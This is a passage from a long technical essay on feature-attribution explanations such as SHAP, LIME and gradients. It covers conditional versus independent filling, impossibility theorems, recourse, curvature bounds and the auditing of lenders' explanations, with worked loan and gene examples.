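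Independent filling distinguishes the two models by running them on inputs such as (1,−1), which never occur. Conditional filling uses only inputs that occur in the data, so it can't show which of the two features a model uses. The 11 and −10 are informative if the features could ever differ, for example because someone changes one of them or a sensor breaks, and absurd if they couldn't.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argued for conditional filling. They warned that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model, and extended Kernel SHAP to allow for the dependence. They also proposed explaining groups of dependent features together. In the example above, the two features as a group get 1 for both models with both kinds of filling, so grouping removes the disagreement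 but doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

Later that year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued the opposite in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They reasoned that dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, so the values that replace it should be statistically independent of the remaining features. They concluded that Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition was wrong and that independent filling, which the SHAP software used to approximate that definition, was right, so efforts to "improve" SHAP by approximating the definition more closely were mistaken.

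Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data depends on the application. A bank's customer wants an explanation that is true to the model, because the model made the decision. A biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug wants one that is true to the data, because the model is only a means of studying the disease.

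The loan experiment used a logistic regression to predict defaults. It set up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, starting with the features with the highest SHAP rankings, and the predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking. This is a weak test, because for a linear model an independent attribution equals the weight times the feature's distance from the average, which is exactly the amount removed by setting that feature to the average.

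The gene experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes than independent filling because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But when they fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, independent filling spread the credit too. Some of the appeal of conditional filling may therefore be a reason to fit a different model.

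The same attribution can be a false alarm for one user and a discovery for another. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years for 25,535 people from four features, including waist circumference but not body mass index. Conditional filling nevertheless gave body mass index some of the credit, and adding it to the explanation reduced the credit of the other features. But someone who had excluded a sensitive feature, and wanted to know whether the model was still relying on it through related ones, would learn something useful. (They point out that a simple analysis of correlations could reveal this too.)

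An explanation can be true to the data without being causal. *Null importance* (2026), which separates several meanings of relevance, defines a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged, so that *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the same for every *x*. Suppose feature 1 is the temperature, feature 2 is a thermometer reading and the outcome is ice-cream sales. Conditional filling gives the reading half the credit, although changing the reading would not affect sales.

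Conditional filling is also harder to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that it requires estimating how the features depend on one another, and describes the debate over when to use which version as ongoing. Researchers have made these estimates with normal distributions, neural networks and the raw data, so two users who both choose conditional filling can still get different attributions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) avoids the choice between versions by splitting the Shapley value into the model's part and the part that comes from dependence between features.

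### When disagreement is not a contradiction

Two explanations can differ without either being wrong if they address different questions. Sarpong and Commey go further, holding that disagreement between methods built on different choices reflects those choices, not the model.

A user who knows what each method computes can learn from disagreements between them, although a disagreement doesn't show that either explanation is wrong. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients give identical results for a linear model when both use the same baseline, so the gap between 0.034 and 0.993 shows that the score curves somewhere between the baseline and the input. The two versions of SHAP give the same results when the features are independent, so a gap between them is evidence that the features are dependent.

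The defence works well for the lender's linear model once we write the numbers out as sentences. "Your income is below average, which lowered your score by 3" doesn't conflict with "your score would rise by 3 for each standard deviation of extra income". The conflict appears only when two bar charts show "income −3" and "income +3". To tell whether two explanations conflict, a user needs to know at least:

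- which output they explain, such as the probability of approval or of refusal
- whether each number is a slope or a contribution, and in what units
- what the contribution is relative to, such as the average applicant or a single reference case
- what happens to the other features when one is absent or changes

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for researchers covers these points and adds others, including the number of samples, tests of faithfulness and known problems. Most attribution charts come with far less information. In their sample report on a credit model, the researcher would disclose a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, and warn that SHAP with independent filling understates their joint effect.

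A fully described explanation can still be wrong about what it is meant to measure. A LIME surrogate that fits badly describes the model poorly near the input, even if SHAP measures something different. Before calling a disagreement between the two methods substantive, Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking that both explain the same output with the same features, comparing their baselines and treatment of absent features, and rerunning each with more samples.

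The last check matters more in ordinary use than it did for Krishna and colleagues, who had already used large samples. In the 2026 experiments reported in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, two runs of SHAP on the same credit model often gave different leading features. Someone comparing one run of SHAP with one run of LIME could easily mistake this noise for a difference between the methods.

### How practitioners chose

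Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of what people do when explanations conflict. The 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, each saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network's COMPAS predictions, with a short description of every method. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation, so a typical defendant's explanations would probably have looked even less alike.

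When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases instead of choosing a method. When they did choose, they clearly favoured some methods over others. They picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in only 7%.

Few of the participants' reasons concerned what the methods compute for the case at hand. About a third were about a method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Nearly a third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. One participant did give the answer that the "different questions" defence requires, saying that the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline person or the model's immediate local behaviour.

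Relying on intuition to choose between explanations is risky if the purpose is to find mistakes in the model. The explanation that exposed the flaw in the newsgroup classifier was useful because "Posting" and "Host" made no sense as evidence of atheism. A user who had another explanation that looked more sensible might have discarded this one.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules, such as using the package with the best documentation, and five had no way to do so. These twelve of the fourteen are the 86% in the paper's summary, so that figure comes from a very small group.

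The other two suggested measuring which explanation is more faithful, but Han and colleagues found that the result can depend on the test. They explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy, changed the features that each method had ranked as least important, and measured how little the prediction changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when they replaced those features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

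## Whether an attribution predicts what happens when a feature changes

Many people read an attribution as a forecast. If income has a positive attribution, they expect a higher income to raise the score, and if the attribution is zero, they conclude income doesn't matter. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a medical study that used Shapley values, defines a positive attribution similarly, to mean that "the feature generally increases the output of the model".

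The lender's linear model already breaks the first half of this reading, because income had a SHAP attribution of −3 although more income would have raised the score. There the repair is simple, since dividing the attribution by the applicant's distance from the average gives the slope. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that no such repair exists for more flexible models. With SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods, no way of interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing. (The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2024.)

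### A model with one feature

Suppose a model has the score f(x) = ax² − x and we want to explain its score at x = 1. The background data consists of two equally common values, √0.6 and −√0.6, or about ±0.77. They average zero and their squares are both 0.6, so the average score is 0.6a. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice about the attribution, which has to be the whole difference between the score and the average:

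$$\phi=(a-1)-0.6a=0.4a-1,\qquad f'(1)=2a-1$$

| *a* | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | +1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +5 |

The signs conflict whenever *a* is between 0.5 and 2.5. At 2.5 the attribution is zero, yet the score is rising steeply.

If *a* comes from a standard normal distribution, the signs conflict in about 30% of draws. Bilodeau and colleagues give a general bound for models of the form axⁿ − x: the sign is wrong at least one time in four. Their calculation gives 0.2858, the probability that *a* lies between 0.5 and 2. For the quadratic, the signs conflict over this range when the background values have an average square of 0.5. An average square of 0.6 widens the range.

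The proof of the bound also depends on an unstated assumption that the background values average zero. With a single background value of 0.8, the attribution becomes 0.36*a* − 0.2, and its sign conflicts with the slope's only when *a* is between 0.5 and 0.56, which happens in about 2% of draws. When the background value is just below the input, SHAP measures something close to the local change the reader wanted.

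With the original background, the attribution's sign correctly predicts whether the score will rise or fall in 69.8% of draws. Predicting a fall every time, without using the attribution, is right in 69.1%. The two results are close because the attribution is negative in 99.4% of draws, so following its sign almost always means predicting a fall.

If we know that the model has the form ax² − x, the attribution's size is much more useful here than its sign. An attribution of φ then means a slope of exactly 5φ + 4, so an attribution of −0.6 means a slope of +1. The impossibility theorem therefore can't apply to this family of models by itself, because it requires models flexible enough for the same attribution to occur with different slopes.

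### Zero for the feature that matters

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small regression tree for which the second half of the common reading fails. The tree has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

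The input to explain is (1,1), where the output is 1. Changing feature 1 raises the output to 1.5, while changing feature 2 leaves it at 1. SHAP nevertheless gives feature 1 an attribution of 0 and feature 2 an attribution of 0.25.

Feature 1 gets zero because its credits in the two possible orders cancel. The average output is 0.75. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected output to 1, a credit of +0.25. Revealing feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and revealing feature 1 afterwards lowers it to 1, a credit of −0.25. Feature 2 gets +0.5 if it is revealed first, when feature 1 might still be 0, and nothing if it is revealed second.

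In an example with three features, only the first can change the prediction, but SHAP gives it an attribution of 0 and gives the other two 0.08 and −0.5.

Létoffé and colleagues treat these results as flaws in SHAP's definition and propose corrected scores. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the expected output with a quantity based on which features guarantee the prediction when held fixed. In the two-feature tree, fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1 and fixing feature 2 doesn't, so feature 1 gets all the credit. The corrected scores show which feature can change the output, but not the direction of the change. The original 0.25 still correctly describes how learning feature 2 moves the expected output, and misleads only a reader who wants to know what to change.

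### Why no rule can beat guessing

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It doesn't cover the plain gradient or LIME, because they aren't complete. Linearity means that adding two models together adds their attributions. The proof needs this property for models that are sums of single-feature functions, such as a function of income plus a function of debt. Income then gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

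Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question, such as whether slightly raising a feature raises the score, as a hypothesis test. The user can apply any rule that turns the attributions into a yes or no answer. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of answering yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is its probability of answering no when no is correct. The researchers measure each on the model for which the rule does worst.

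A user who ignores the attributions and answers yes 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Any other rate of guessing also gives a total of 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the attributions does better:

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

This requires two assumptions. First, for any model in the class of possible models, the class must also contain models that behave the same near the input but differently further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this because they can build a function from many linear pieces. Second, some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.

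A case with one feature shows how the construction works. The input is x = 0, the background values are −1 and 1, equally common, and the user wants to know what the model does between −0.1 and 0.1. Here are three models, each with straight lines between the points in the table:

| Model near x = 0 | Score at −1 | at −0.1 | at 0 | at 0.1 | at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
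| Falling | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three models score 0 at the input and average 1 over the background, so by completeness each has an attribution of −1. A rule that outputs "rising" with probability *p* when given −1 therefore does so for all three. It is correct for the rising model with probability *p* and for the falling one with probability 1 − *p*, so its sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 1.

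The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Choose any two behaviours near the input that the user wants to tell apart.
2. Build one model with each behaviour.
3. Leave both models alone near the input, and raise or lower their scores where the background data lies until their attributions match.
4. If there are several features, use linearity to do this for one feature at a time.

It doesn't help to also know the other features' attributions, the input and the background data, because these are all the same for both models.

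*VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a variance-based attribution method, reports this mechanism in trained networks. At the point (0,0), SHAP gave both features positive attributions. With a second dataset, in which a distant group of points had a different relationship between inputs and outputs, SHAP's attribution for the second feature became negative and its attribution for the first rose. The pattern was much the same when SHAP explained the true functions instead of the networks, so training did not cause it. LIME's attributions changed less.

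### Ordinary models and suspicious ones

An attribution method that fails in the worst case may still work in practice. Nobody deliberately trains a credit model with a kink right beside a particular applicant, and the theorem doesn't estimate how common such models are.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on 20 inputs. One test was whether attributions could show which way to change a feature to get a desired result, as recourse requires. The other was whether they could show that the network relied on a feature at all. On tabular data, gradients and LIME could beat SHAP, even though SHAP has more appealing mathematical properties. On images, every method performed close to chance.

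These networks came from ordinary training, so the poor results don't depend on someone designing a model to defeat the explanation. In the image experiments, gradients and LIME did little better than guessing, even though the theorem doesn't apply to them because they aren't complete.

The worst case matters to some users, such as an auditor who suspects a lender of hiding something and so can't assume that the lender's model is ordinary. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, note that earlier researchers disguised an unfair model as a fair one by exploiting SHAP's use of inputs outside the data.

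### Dividing credit and forecasting changes

Another defence is that SHAP was never meant to predict what happens when a feature changes. A fair division of a team's past winnings needn't predict how the team would do if one player trained harder. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* accepts the theorem and takes this view of SHAP. It warns that a positive Shapley value doesn't mean increasing the feature would increase the prediction, and that Shapley values can't support a claim about how many points a higher income would add to a credit score.

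This defence is right about the mathematics, and the −3 for the applicant's income is a valid division of credit. But accepting it means conceding that SHAP can't do what many of its users want. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that Shapley values aren't a natural solution to the goals people have for explanations. Readers aren't entirely to blame for the confusion, since a chart of signed bars labelled with feature names looks so much like a chart of effects.

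*φ-Table* (2025) summarises SHAP results for a whole dataset and reports the size of a feature's importance separately from its direction. A feature with a U-shaped effect, for example, can be very important without having a consistent direction. The table then shows high importance beside a coefficient whose interval includes zero, so readers can see that they shouldn't assume more of the feature means a higher score. This helps them understand the model in general, but it doesn't predict how an individual applicant's score would change.

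### When zero does mean that a feature can go

Researchers often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over many inputs and discard features with low averages. This looks safer than relying on one explanation. In the two-feature tree, for example, feature 1 gets 0 at (1,1) and (0,1), 0.5 at (1,0), and −0.5 at (0,0). Its average absolute value is 0.25, so researchers would keep the feature.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that the average can fail too. In their example, the data lies on a ring in two dimensions. The model's output on the ring depends on both features, yet SHAP gives the first feature an attribution of exactly zero at every point of the ring. The researchers chose the model's outputs off the ring, where there is no data but SHAP still runs the model, to cancel that feature's attribution.

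They also found that the practice is safe if the SHAP values are computed over what they call the extended support. This is every combination of values that the features could take if they were independent, which for the ring fills in the empty areas. A feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in it.

To apply this, one shuffles each column of the data table separately, computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows, and averages their absolute values. A small average for a feature guarantees that removing it has only a small effect on the predictions. The guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP directly, even if it approximates the exact Shapley values badly.

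Shuffling makes the test cautious. Suppose two features are always equal in the real data and a model uses only the first. It would make the same predictions on that data if given the second instead, but the first feature's average would still be large, because shuffling breaks the link between them. The guarantee also concerns a feature's effect over the whole shuffled dataset, so a zero in one applicant's explanation is as ambiguous as before.

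### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust, even if it is designed for recourse. A method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a change that is within the user's reach and improves the outcome enough, whenever such a change exists. It is robust if a small change in the input never makes the attributions jump. The proof doesn't assume completeness or linearity.

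The score x² shows why. Suppose users can change *x* by at most 1 and want to raise the score by at least 0.5. Moving one unit to the right changes the score by 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −0.25. Moving one unit to the left changes it by −2x + 1, which is enough if x is at most 0.25. To point users in a direction that works, the attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it doesn't jump, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives users no direction even though moving one unit either way would work.

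SmoothGrad, for example, gives this model an attribution of 2x. It never jumps, and it fails at x = 0.

Fokkema and colleagues also consider a model that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the two are equally bright, darkening only one of them would help. For one such rejected picture, the gradient methods and LIME with its default image segments gave every pixel zero. LIME with hand-drawn segments gave all pixels the same large positive value, and SHAP gave them a tiny negative one. Brightening or darkening the whole picture does not increase the contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped someone get the picture accepted.

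Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, always provide recourse if it is within reach, because they name the nearest input that gets the desired result. But their advice can change abruptly between similar inputs. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, a person just left of the centre is told to move left, while a person just right of it is told to move right. Exact ties, like the one at the centre, are rare, but Fokkema and colleagues caution that everyone in a neighbourhood around each tie can find someone almost identical to them who gets very different advice.

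They conclude that recourse should take priority over robustness, which seems right. In the x² example, a jump does the user little harm, because both directions work on either side of it. Better still, an explanation could list all the directions that work, which would remove most of the need for jumps. For simple enough models, including linear ones, a single attribution can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

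The recourse theorem applies to every attribution method, but it shows only that at least one user gets no useful advice. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that users of complete and linear methods do no better than guessing, but it doesn't cover other methods.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can find out what happens when a feature changes by changing it. To learn whether a lower debt would have led to approval, enter the lower debt and look at the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, and they report that this simple approach can outperform many more complex attribution methods. (LEAF's check of whether crossing the surrogate's boundary also crosses the model's includes a query of this kind.)

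The number of model evaluations needed depends on which changes are tested. Raising and lowering each of ten features separately by a fixed amount takes 20 evaluations, plus one for the original input. This misses effects that appear only when several features change together. Testing every combination of raising, lowering or keeping each feature would take 3¹⁰ evaluations, or 59,049.

Random sampling usually takes fewer evaluations. If 1% of the changes a user is willing to consider would reverse the decision, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does, however many features there are. A stricter guarantee takes more evaluations, about 20,000 for ten features jointly according to Bilodeau and colleagues. That is still fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Kernel SHAP needs to cover all subsets of ten features with 100 background rows.

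For a single feature, *Shapley Values* recommends a ceteris paribus plot, which shows the model's score as that feature varies and the others stay fixed. This plot would show the hump in the sin(πx) model, where SHAP's attribution was zero. It also shows how far the feature has to move before the score changes direction, which a single weight cannot show. An ICE plot shows the same kind of curve for many inputs at once.

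A drawback of querying the model directly is that the user has to choose which features to change, by how much and in what combinations, and the answer covers only those changes. Even if a random search finds no change that works, one may still exist. An attribution chart doesn't require the user to make these choices, but it depends on others made for them, such as the choice of background data or neighbourhood width.

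A query can also change one feature while holding the others fixed, even when that couldn't happen in practice. An applicant who takes a second job to raise their income, for example, may also have to report a shorter time in their present job. Sarpong and Commey call the confusion of attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses, and a careless query can lead to the same confusion. If the applicant's plan would change both income and time in the job, the query has to change both.

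## Which models allow an informative explanation

People who have been refused a loan usually can't run the lender's model. They have the decision, perhaps an explanation, and whatever they know about the kind of model the lender uses. In a paper revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues worked out when the explanation adds information to the decision and that background knowledge. It does if the applicant knows that the model is simple enough. If the model could be arbitrarily complicated, neither a gradient nor a set of SHAP values supports any firm conclusion about its scores for other inputs. This result goes further than the theorem about complete and linear methods, which didn't cover gradients.

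### What a reader can rule out

The definition compares what the reader knows before and after seeing the explanation:

1. Start with every model the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep the models that give this applicant the score they received. Call this set 𝓕_predict.
3. From those, keep the models that would also get the same explanation for this applicant. Call this smaller set 𝓕_explain.
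4. Draw a random sample *S* of other inputs. For each set, list every combination of scores that its models could give the sample. These combinations are called labelings.
5. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that 𝓕_explain allows fewer labelings than 𝓕_predict.

In symbols, the last condition is

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

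It isn't enough to stop at step 3 and ask whether the explanation eliminates any models, because almost every explanation eliminates some, and those may not matter. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero wherever it exists, so a gradient of zero eliminates only the trees with a split exactly at the applicant's values. Moving that split slightly gives a tree that fits the explanation and scores everyone in the sample as before, so the reader has learned nothing about other people's scores.

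The test is still easy to pass. An explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around the applicant, because a random sample has some chance of landing there. Günther and colleagues therefore treat passing the test as a minimum requirement, not as proof that an explanation is useful.

The result also depends on what the reader already knows. For a linear model, the score and the gradient together determine the whole model. But if the reader already knew that every weight was 1, the gradient would add no information.

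### Why a gradient reveals so little

Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Suppose a model gives the applicant the right score but has the wrong gradient there, and we draw a finite sample of other people. With probability 1, none of them has exactly the applicant's values, so some small region around the applicant contains nobody else in the sample. We can change the model inside that region so that it has the right gradient at the applicant. The altered model fits the explanation and gives everyone in the sample the same score as before. Any labeling of the sample that was possible before the explanation is therefore still possible after it.

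Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't help. Even knowing that the model stays very close to a straight line is not enough, because a tiny ripple can change the slope at the applicant's position. For example, adding 0.001 sin(2000*x*) to a score changes its slope at *x* = 0 by 2 but changes the score by at most 0.001.

Limiting curvature, which is how fast the slope can change, does help. The ripple's curvature reaches 4,000, so any modest limit excludes it. When both slopes and curvature are bounded, the slope near the applicant must stay close to its value at the applicant's position, and Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are then informative. If the slope is *s* and changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, moving less than 2*s*/*L* in the uphill direction is certain to raise the score.

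The theorem concerns exact gradients, but similar reasoning applies to LIME when it samples continuous values. LIME queries the model at finitely many points, and a differentiable function can match the model at all of them while taking any values at finitely many others.

### SHAP and the depth of a tree

The theorem covers the usual version of SHAP, with independent filling, even though SHAP uses the model's scores for inputs far from the applicant. This version runs the model mostly on inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. Inputs that share none affect the result only through the average score. If the features are continuous, a randomly chosen person almost certainly shares no exact value with the applicant. A SHAP explanation therefore constrains the model's scores for inputs that nobody in the sample has, plus the overall average score.

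A decision tree of unlimited depth can satisfy those restrictions and still do anything on the sample. Keep the original scores wherever an input shares a value with the applicant. Put each sampled person in a tiny leaf of their own, with whatever score you like. Then adjust the score in some other region until the average is right again. (This last step needs some room. If scores can't exceed 1 and the model gives everyone a 1, the average alone reveals the entire model.)

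The same is true of sums of one-feature functions, if each function can be a tree of unlimited depth. This is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly for such models. But it recovers the contribution of income only at the applicant's income, and the contribution could be completely different at an income one dollar higher.

The proof doesn't apply directly to features with only a few possible values, such as whether someone rents or owns their home. Many people share the applicant's value for such a feature, so the inputs SHAP uses can match those of real people.

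SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. A simple example is a tree with one split on a single feature, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant with the value 0.30 has a score of 0.2, and SHAP gives the feature −0.4, so the average score must be 0.6. If someone at 0.31 had a score of 0.9, the split would have to lie between 0.30 and 0.31. Everyone above it would then also score 0.9, and the average would be at least 0.68. The explanation therefore rules out a score of 0.9 at 0.31. A deeper tree could give that score and still average 0.6 by scoring people elsewhere low.

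The general proof works the same way. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* leaves, and Günther and colleagues choose a sample that uses up all of them, leaving none to correct the average. But the proof uses only the sum of the SHAP values, which gives the average score. The procedure that credited everything to the postcode gives the same average, so it is informative for shallow trees too. This half of the theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP's division of credit among the features is useful.

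The depth limit is also less reassuring in practice because lenders use sums of many trees. A sum of 100 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 300. The theorem still applies, but a sample that covered 2^300 leaves would need more people than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### More explanations of the same model

If gradients or SHAP values are uninformative for one applicant, collecting them for any finite number of applicants doesn't make them informative. For gradients, one can change the model separately around each applicant. For SHAP, one keeps the scores unchanged for all inputs that share a value with any of the explained applicants, and these inputs still have probability zero.

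This is consistent with the earlier result that a feature with a small average SHAP value over shuffled data is safe to discard. That result holds for the average over the whole distribution, which a finite sample can only estimate. Günther and colleagues require certainty, and they leave open what a reader could conclude with high probability from many explanations.

### What a curvature bound buys

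Suppose an applicant's risk score is 0.7, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.5. The slope for one feature is −0.4, and the applicant can increase that feature by 1. A straight line with that slope predicts a new score of 0.3, which would mean approval.

If the slope changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, it changes by at most *Lt* over a distance *t*. Integrating this bound over a step of length 1 gives an error of at most *L*/2.

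| *L* | Largest error | Possible scores after the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Must change |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Borderline |
| 1 | 0.5 | Up to 0.8 | Could go either way |

With *L* = 1, the applicant's risk score could rise. A smaller step wouldn't guarantee approval either, because the highest possible score after a step of *t* is 0.7 − 0.4*t* + 0.5*t*², which never falls below 0.62. The slope guarantees this applicant's approval at some step size only if *L* is below 0.4.

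Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use the same reasoning to prove that a network's decision must change within a certain distance, or that it can't change within a shorter one. If the example has only this one feature and *L* = 0.2, their formulas show that the decision changes between 0.45 and 0.59. The straight line alone puts the change at 0.5, with no bound on the error.

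### How anyone could know the bound

An applicant can't read *L* off an explanation. Someone with access to the model has to calculate it, and for a neural network Entesari and colleagues do this layer by layer. Suppose the layers so far have a slope of at most *a* and a curvature of at most *c*, and the next layer has a slope of at most *A* and a curvature of at most *C*. By the chain rule, the curvature of the combination is at most

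$$C\,a^2+A\,c$$

Such bounds grow quickly with depth. If every layer has a slope of at most 2 and a curvature of at most 1, the bound is 1 for one layer, 6 for two, 28 for three and 120 for four. The true curvature may be much lower, because the calculation assumes that every layer is at its steepest and most curved at the same input. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reported that its bounds increased significantly with depth unless training penalised curvature, and that they were probably loose for very deep networks. Computing exact values is impractical for large networks. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) notes that even finding the smallest valid limit on a network's slope is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

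A lender could instead train a model to have low curvature, for example by using the calculated bound as a penalty. More information about the model at the applicant's position can also help. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) adds the curvature at the input and a limit on how fast it changes. In the loan example with *L* = 1, suppose the curvature at the applicant's position is 0.1 and changes by at most 0.3 per unit. The new score is then at most 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.4, so the decision must change after all.

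These methods need smooth networks. Many networks use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at a kink, so no finite *L* holds across it. Integer programming can find the exact range of a ReLU network's scores, but it scales poorly. Tree-based models, which lenders often use, have no useful slope.

Günther and colleagues also suggest attaching a guarantee to the individual explanation that the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate within a stated distance of the applicant. They proved that this guarantee makes a gradient informative even if the model could be very curved elsewhere. The applicant in the example would need a guarantee covering a distance of at least 1.

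In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024), Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues estimate how far from an input an explanation holds when they can only query the model. They sample points in a box around the input and check whether the explanation's score is close enough to the model's at every point. If it is, they try a larger box, and if not, a smaller one. They tested this on LIME and SHAP explanations of tabular and image models.

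Random queries can miss a small region where the explanation fails. If that region takes up a millionth of the box, 10,000 queries have only a 1% chance of hitting it. The boxes can also be very small. In one synthetic test, the model summed its features and the explanation gave each a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. These errors add up towards the corners of the box, so with a permitted error of 0.25, the explanation was valid only up to 0.1 in each direction for ten features and 0.001 for a thousand. Even an error of 0.25 would be too large for the loan applicant, whose predicted 0.3 could then be 0.55.

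### Trained models, images and debugging

In the negative theorems, a model counts as possible however unlikely training is to produce it. A lender's network probably doesn't have a tiny ripple exactly at the applicant's position. If most networks that slope downwards at that position are also lower one unit away, the slope is useful evidence that this network is lower there too, though not a guarantee. Experiments would have to establish how often this holds. The tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which every method was close to chance on images, are a reason not to assume that it usually does.

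Günther and colleagues restrict their claims to tabular data, but they note a parallel with images. The gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to resist small alterations often make sense to people. This fits the theorem, since such training should limit how abruptly a model's output can change. But a gradient can look sensible without supporting any conclusion about how the model behaves on other images.

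These explanations can help people find real bugs even if they are uninformative in the theorems' sense. The developers of the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", for example, didn't have to trust the explanation. They could count how often "Posting" appeared in each class, or delete the word and run the model again, and a false lead would have wasted only a few minutes.

An applicant can do neither. And although a suspicious explanation can lead a developer to a bug, a series of normal-looking ones doesn't show that there are no bugs.

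### Checking explanations from outside

The explanations discussed so far were honest, but a lender accused of discrimination has a reason to give misleading ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied whether outsiders could detect this by pooling the explanations they receive. In their setup, an auditor gets a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, but can't query the model. Each explanation again consists of a region and a simple classifier, and the auditor tries to estimate how many of these classifiers disagree with the model more often than a chosen limit.

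To check one explanation, the auditor needs other people who fall inside its region. If the smallest region covers a share λ of the population, the number of people the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ. With substantially fewer, any auditing method will fail at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. With enough people, the auditor can succeed by splitting the sample in two and using one half to check the explanations given to the other.

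But the regions can be very small. In the earlier example of three concentric spheres, a reasonably accurate linear explanation with ten features covered at most one person in 19,683. Finding 100 people in that region would take a sample of about two million. With 20 features, the sample would need to be about 116 billion.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users, including those organised by charities, can't audit explanations of complex models with many features, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. That seems right in general, although a crude deception might still show up in a smaller sample. Passing such an audit also wouldn't prove much, since an explanation can match the model closely in its region and still mislead in other ways.

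*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial workaround that keeps the model secret. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without revealing its weights. With each decision, it supplies a proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model. For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds.

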